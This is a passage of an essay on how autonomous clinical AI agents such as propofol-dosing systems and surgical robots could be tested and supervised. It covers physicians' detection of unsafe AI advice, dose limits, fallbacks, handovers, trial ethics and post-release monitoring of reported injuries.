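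The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Asking would probably have prevented the harm on a ward, but it protects the patient less during an operation, when the pump keeps running while a colleague is on the way.

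The nurse also tried to change each physician's decision on one of the unsafe recommendations, with up to three scripted arguments. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the treatment to accepting it.

Each recommendation came with explanations, but these didn't clearly help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704). They did not clearly look more often at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings had no relation to how much they looked at the explanations, so a favorable questionnaire is poor evidence that explanations help physicians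 catch mistakes.

The 83% detection rate allows a rough estimate of how much supervision reduces the testing needed. Suppose a hospital would tolerate one uncorrected disaster in 10,000 operations. If the supervisor misses 17% of the agent's dangerous decisions, the agent could make one in about every 1,700 operations. By the rule of three, showing that it does no worse takes about 5,100 operations without a dangerous decision, compared with 30,000 if there were no supervisor. This is a reduction by a factor of about six, though the study's 95% interval for the detection rate (75% to 91%) means the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 11. Even so, 5,100 operations is far more than the 15 volunteers in the propofol study.

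Real supervisors might do better or worse than 83%. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, which may have made them easier to spot. It may also have helped that a third of the advice was unsafe, that the physicians had no time pressure, and that they knew nobody had tested the system prospectively. But a real ward has other staff who might notice a mistake, whereas the nurse in the experiment argued for it. Physicians also disagree about the right doses for sepsis, which may explain many of the safe recommendations they stopped.

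The biggest difference is probably how much attention each decision gets. The 19 physicians in the eye-tracking study spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, and a propofol agent would make about 65 decisions in that time. Dangerous decisions should also be much rarer than one in three. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, and physicians still stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the rates seen in the study, just one stop in 350 would prevent an unsafe treatment. An anesthesiologist who finds that nearly every intervention was unnecessary may well intervene less.

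Supervisors also need time to react. An alarm on the infusion rate is more useful than one on the BIS, because the BIS lags behind the dose and would reveal an overdose later. A surgical robot may leave even less time, since it can close a clip on the wrong vessel before the surgeon can react. The surgeon would need to approve that step beforehand.

Supervisors may also lose their skill at manual dosing over the years. If an agent handles 90% of a trainee's cases, a trainee who would have dosed 400 patients by hand doses only 40. The agent would also tend to hand over control at difficult moments, which the trainee would then have to manage with less practice at easy ones. Hospitals could check for this loss of skill by testing anesthesiologists on manual dosing in a simulator before adopting an agent and again a year later.

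A better test of supervision would have anesthesiologists oversee several long, uneventful simulated operations and then introduce a single fault in the third hour. It would mainly measure the time from the fault to an adequate correction. Simulation would suit this test because the anesthesiologists being tested are real.

### Dose limits, fallbacks and handovers

A dose limit may still allow a lot of harm. The propofol agent that Moore's team tested could give at most 60 mg a minute, which for a 75 kg patient is 48 mg per kg per hour, about nine times the average maintenance dose in the CONCERT-CL trial. Five minutes at that limit would deliver as much propofol as 45 minutes of ordinary maintenance. An agent that also induces anesthesia needs a high limit at the start, so a developer could add a lower limit for maintenance and another on the total dose over any ten minutes. An upper limit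 does not stop an agent from giving too little propofol and letting the patient wake up.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) based the AI Clinician's limits on the harms it could cause. They defined four clinical hazards in treating sepsis, identified unsafe scenarios and wrote constraints to restrict the agent's choices. This approach is more informative than a single maximum dose, because the same dose can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another.

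To test whether dose limits cap the harm, a tester can replace the agent with a program that always gives the worst dose the limits allow. If a simulated frail patient comes to serious harm before a clinician could plausibly respond, the limits are too loose. The tester also has to rerun the real agent with the limits switched on, because blocking a dose changes the patient's next state and may lead to situations that were absent from the agent's training.

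The fallback for a lost BIS signal needs the same scrutiny. Keeping the last infusion rate is simple but can be dangerous with an agent that changes the rate every few seconds. If the agent had just paused the pump because the BIS was slightly low, the patient would eventually wake if the rate stayed at zero. If it had just given a short burst, continuing at that rate would cause an overdose. The average rate over the last several minutes would usually be safer. The developer should test any fallback from the states in which the agent fails, because one that works well from a stable BIS of 50 may not rescue a patient who is already at 25.

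Robots also need a safe way to stop. A robot that freezes while stretching tissue keeps pulling on it as the patient breathes, but letting go may drop the tissue over a bleeding vessel. The right response depends on the step of the task, so testers should interrupt the robot during each one.

*Handover conditions* determine when the agent must return control to the clinician. They might include a poor signal, several minutes at the dose limit, or a BIS that stays off target despite repeated corrections. Testers need to count false handovers as well as missed ones, because people will learn to dismiss the alarm if the agent hands over ten times an hour. Handing control back to the agent can also go wrong. If the anesthesiologist has just injected propofol by hand and the agent has no record of it, the agent may add more while that dose is still taking effect.

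### Who should go first?

A trial is fair to its first patients only if experts are uncertain whether the agent would be worse for them than usual care. Before the trial, the team should also remove the risks that earlier stages could reveal. For example, if the team tests the agent in a person before testing it with a real pump connected to a simulated patient, it exposes that person to faults that a laboratory test could have found.

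Healthy volunteers gain nothing medically from an anesthetic, so their risk has to be very small. Surgical patients need an anesthetic anyway, and it makes sense to start with fairly healthy people having short operations with little expected blood loss. But if trials stop there, frail patients will first be exposed to the agent after its release, without the protections of a trial. The team should therefore admit older and sicker patients in steps and check the results before each step. *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment* (2026) says that IDEAL's exploration stage should estimate effectiveness in a large, varied and representative population.

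Patients should know that a program trained by trial and error will choose their doses, how many people it has treated, and that serious harms could be too rare to have appeared yet. They should also know who will be watching, what that person can do, who pays for treatment if something goes wrong, and that they can have an ordinary anesthetic instead. An anesthetized patient can't withdraw from the study, so the consent form should say when the team will switch the agent off on the patient's behalf. IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) lists accountability for errors by partly autonomous systems as a new ethical problem, and it would be unfair to leave that question open until the first injury.

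Clinicians need protection too. If researchers record how often an anesthesiologist overrides the agent, the anesthesiologist is also a research subject and should consent to being studied. Their manager shouldn't use the figures to discourage overrides.

Delaying the use of a helpful agent can also harm patients. If an agent prevented one in 20 of the 881 cardiac arrests that the UK audit counted in a year, each year of delay would mean about 44 avoidable arrests. An agent that increased arrests by the same proportion would cause about 44 more each year, and the increase might go unnoticed in the national figures because the count can easily change by that much between years by chance. A harmful agent could therefore stay in use for a long time, whereas a randomized trial would delay a helpful one only until the trial ended.

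The argument that delay harms patients is strongest where usual care is poor. A hospital with no anesthesiologist has more to gain from a good agent than a hospital with one for every operation, but it has nobody qualified to supervise the agent. The argument is weak so far for well-staffed hospitals, because even conventional automatic controllers haven't clearly improved patients' outcomes. Introducing the agent at different hospitals in a random order could reduce the harm from waiting. If the agent is good, some patients benefit before the study ends, and the hospitals still waiting provide a comparison.

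### Watching for harm after release

Once an agent is in routine use, most regulators rely partly on reports of injuries and malfunctions. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of such reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to the full text, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports in the roughly three years before the system's maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people. Two patients had strokes after alleged damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

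The reports are unconfirmed and can't prove that the AI caused any injury. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. The comparison also doesn't account for the number of operations performed with TruDi. If surgeons used it much more often after 2021, the number of reports could rise even if each operation became safer, and publicity can prompt more reports. TruDi also isn't an RL agent. Its software identifies anatomy and calculates a path, and the surgeon moves the instruments.

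If the allegations are right, though, they expose a weakness in supervision. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. A surgeon with full control can still miss an error when the information needed to notice it comes from the faulty system. An anesthesiologist has a similar problem when judging a propofol agent by the same misleading BIS reading the agent relied on.

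Reports on other devices are no easier to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are stronger evidence. A study that Reuters cites linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. The first year therefore deserves the closest monitoring.

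Hospitals would need to record every operation that used a dosing agent, including the uneventful ones, with the software version, doses, overrides and handovers. They could then calculate event rates and compare them with those of similar patients treated without the agent. Near misses would show problems soonest. At the UK audit's rates, a hospital with 10,000 anesthetics a year would expect about 22 episodes of severe bradycardia a year, but only one resulting cardiac arrest every five years.

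Somebody then has to act on the figures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. Before using an agent routinely, a hospital should decide the rate of overrides or near misses at which it will switch the agent off, who has the authority to do so, and how it will keep enough staff able to dose by hand.
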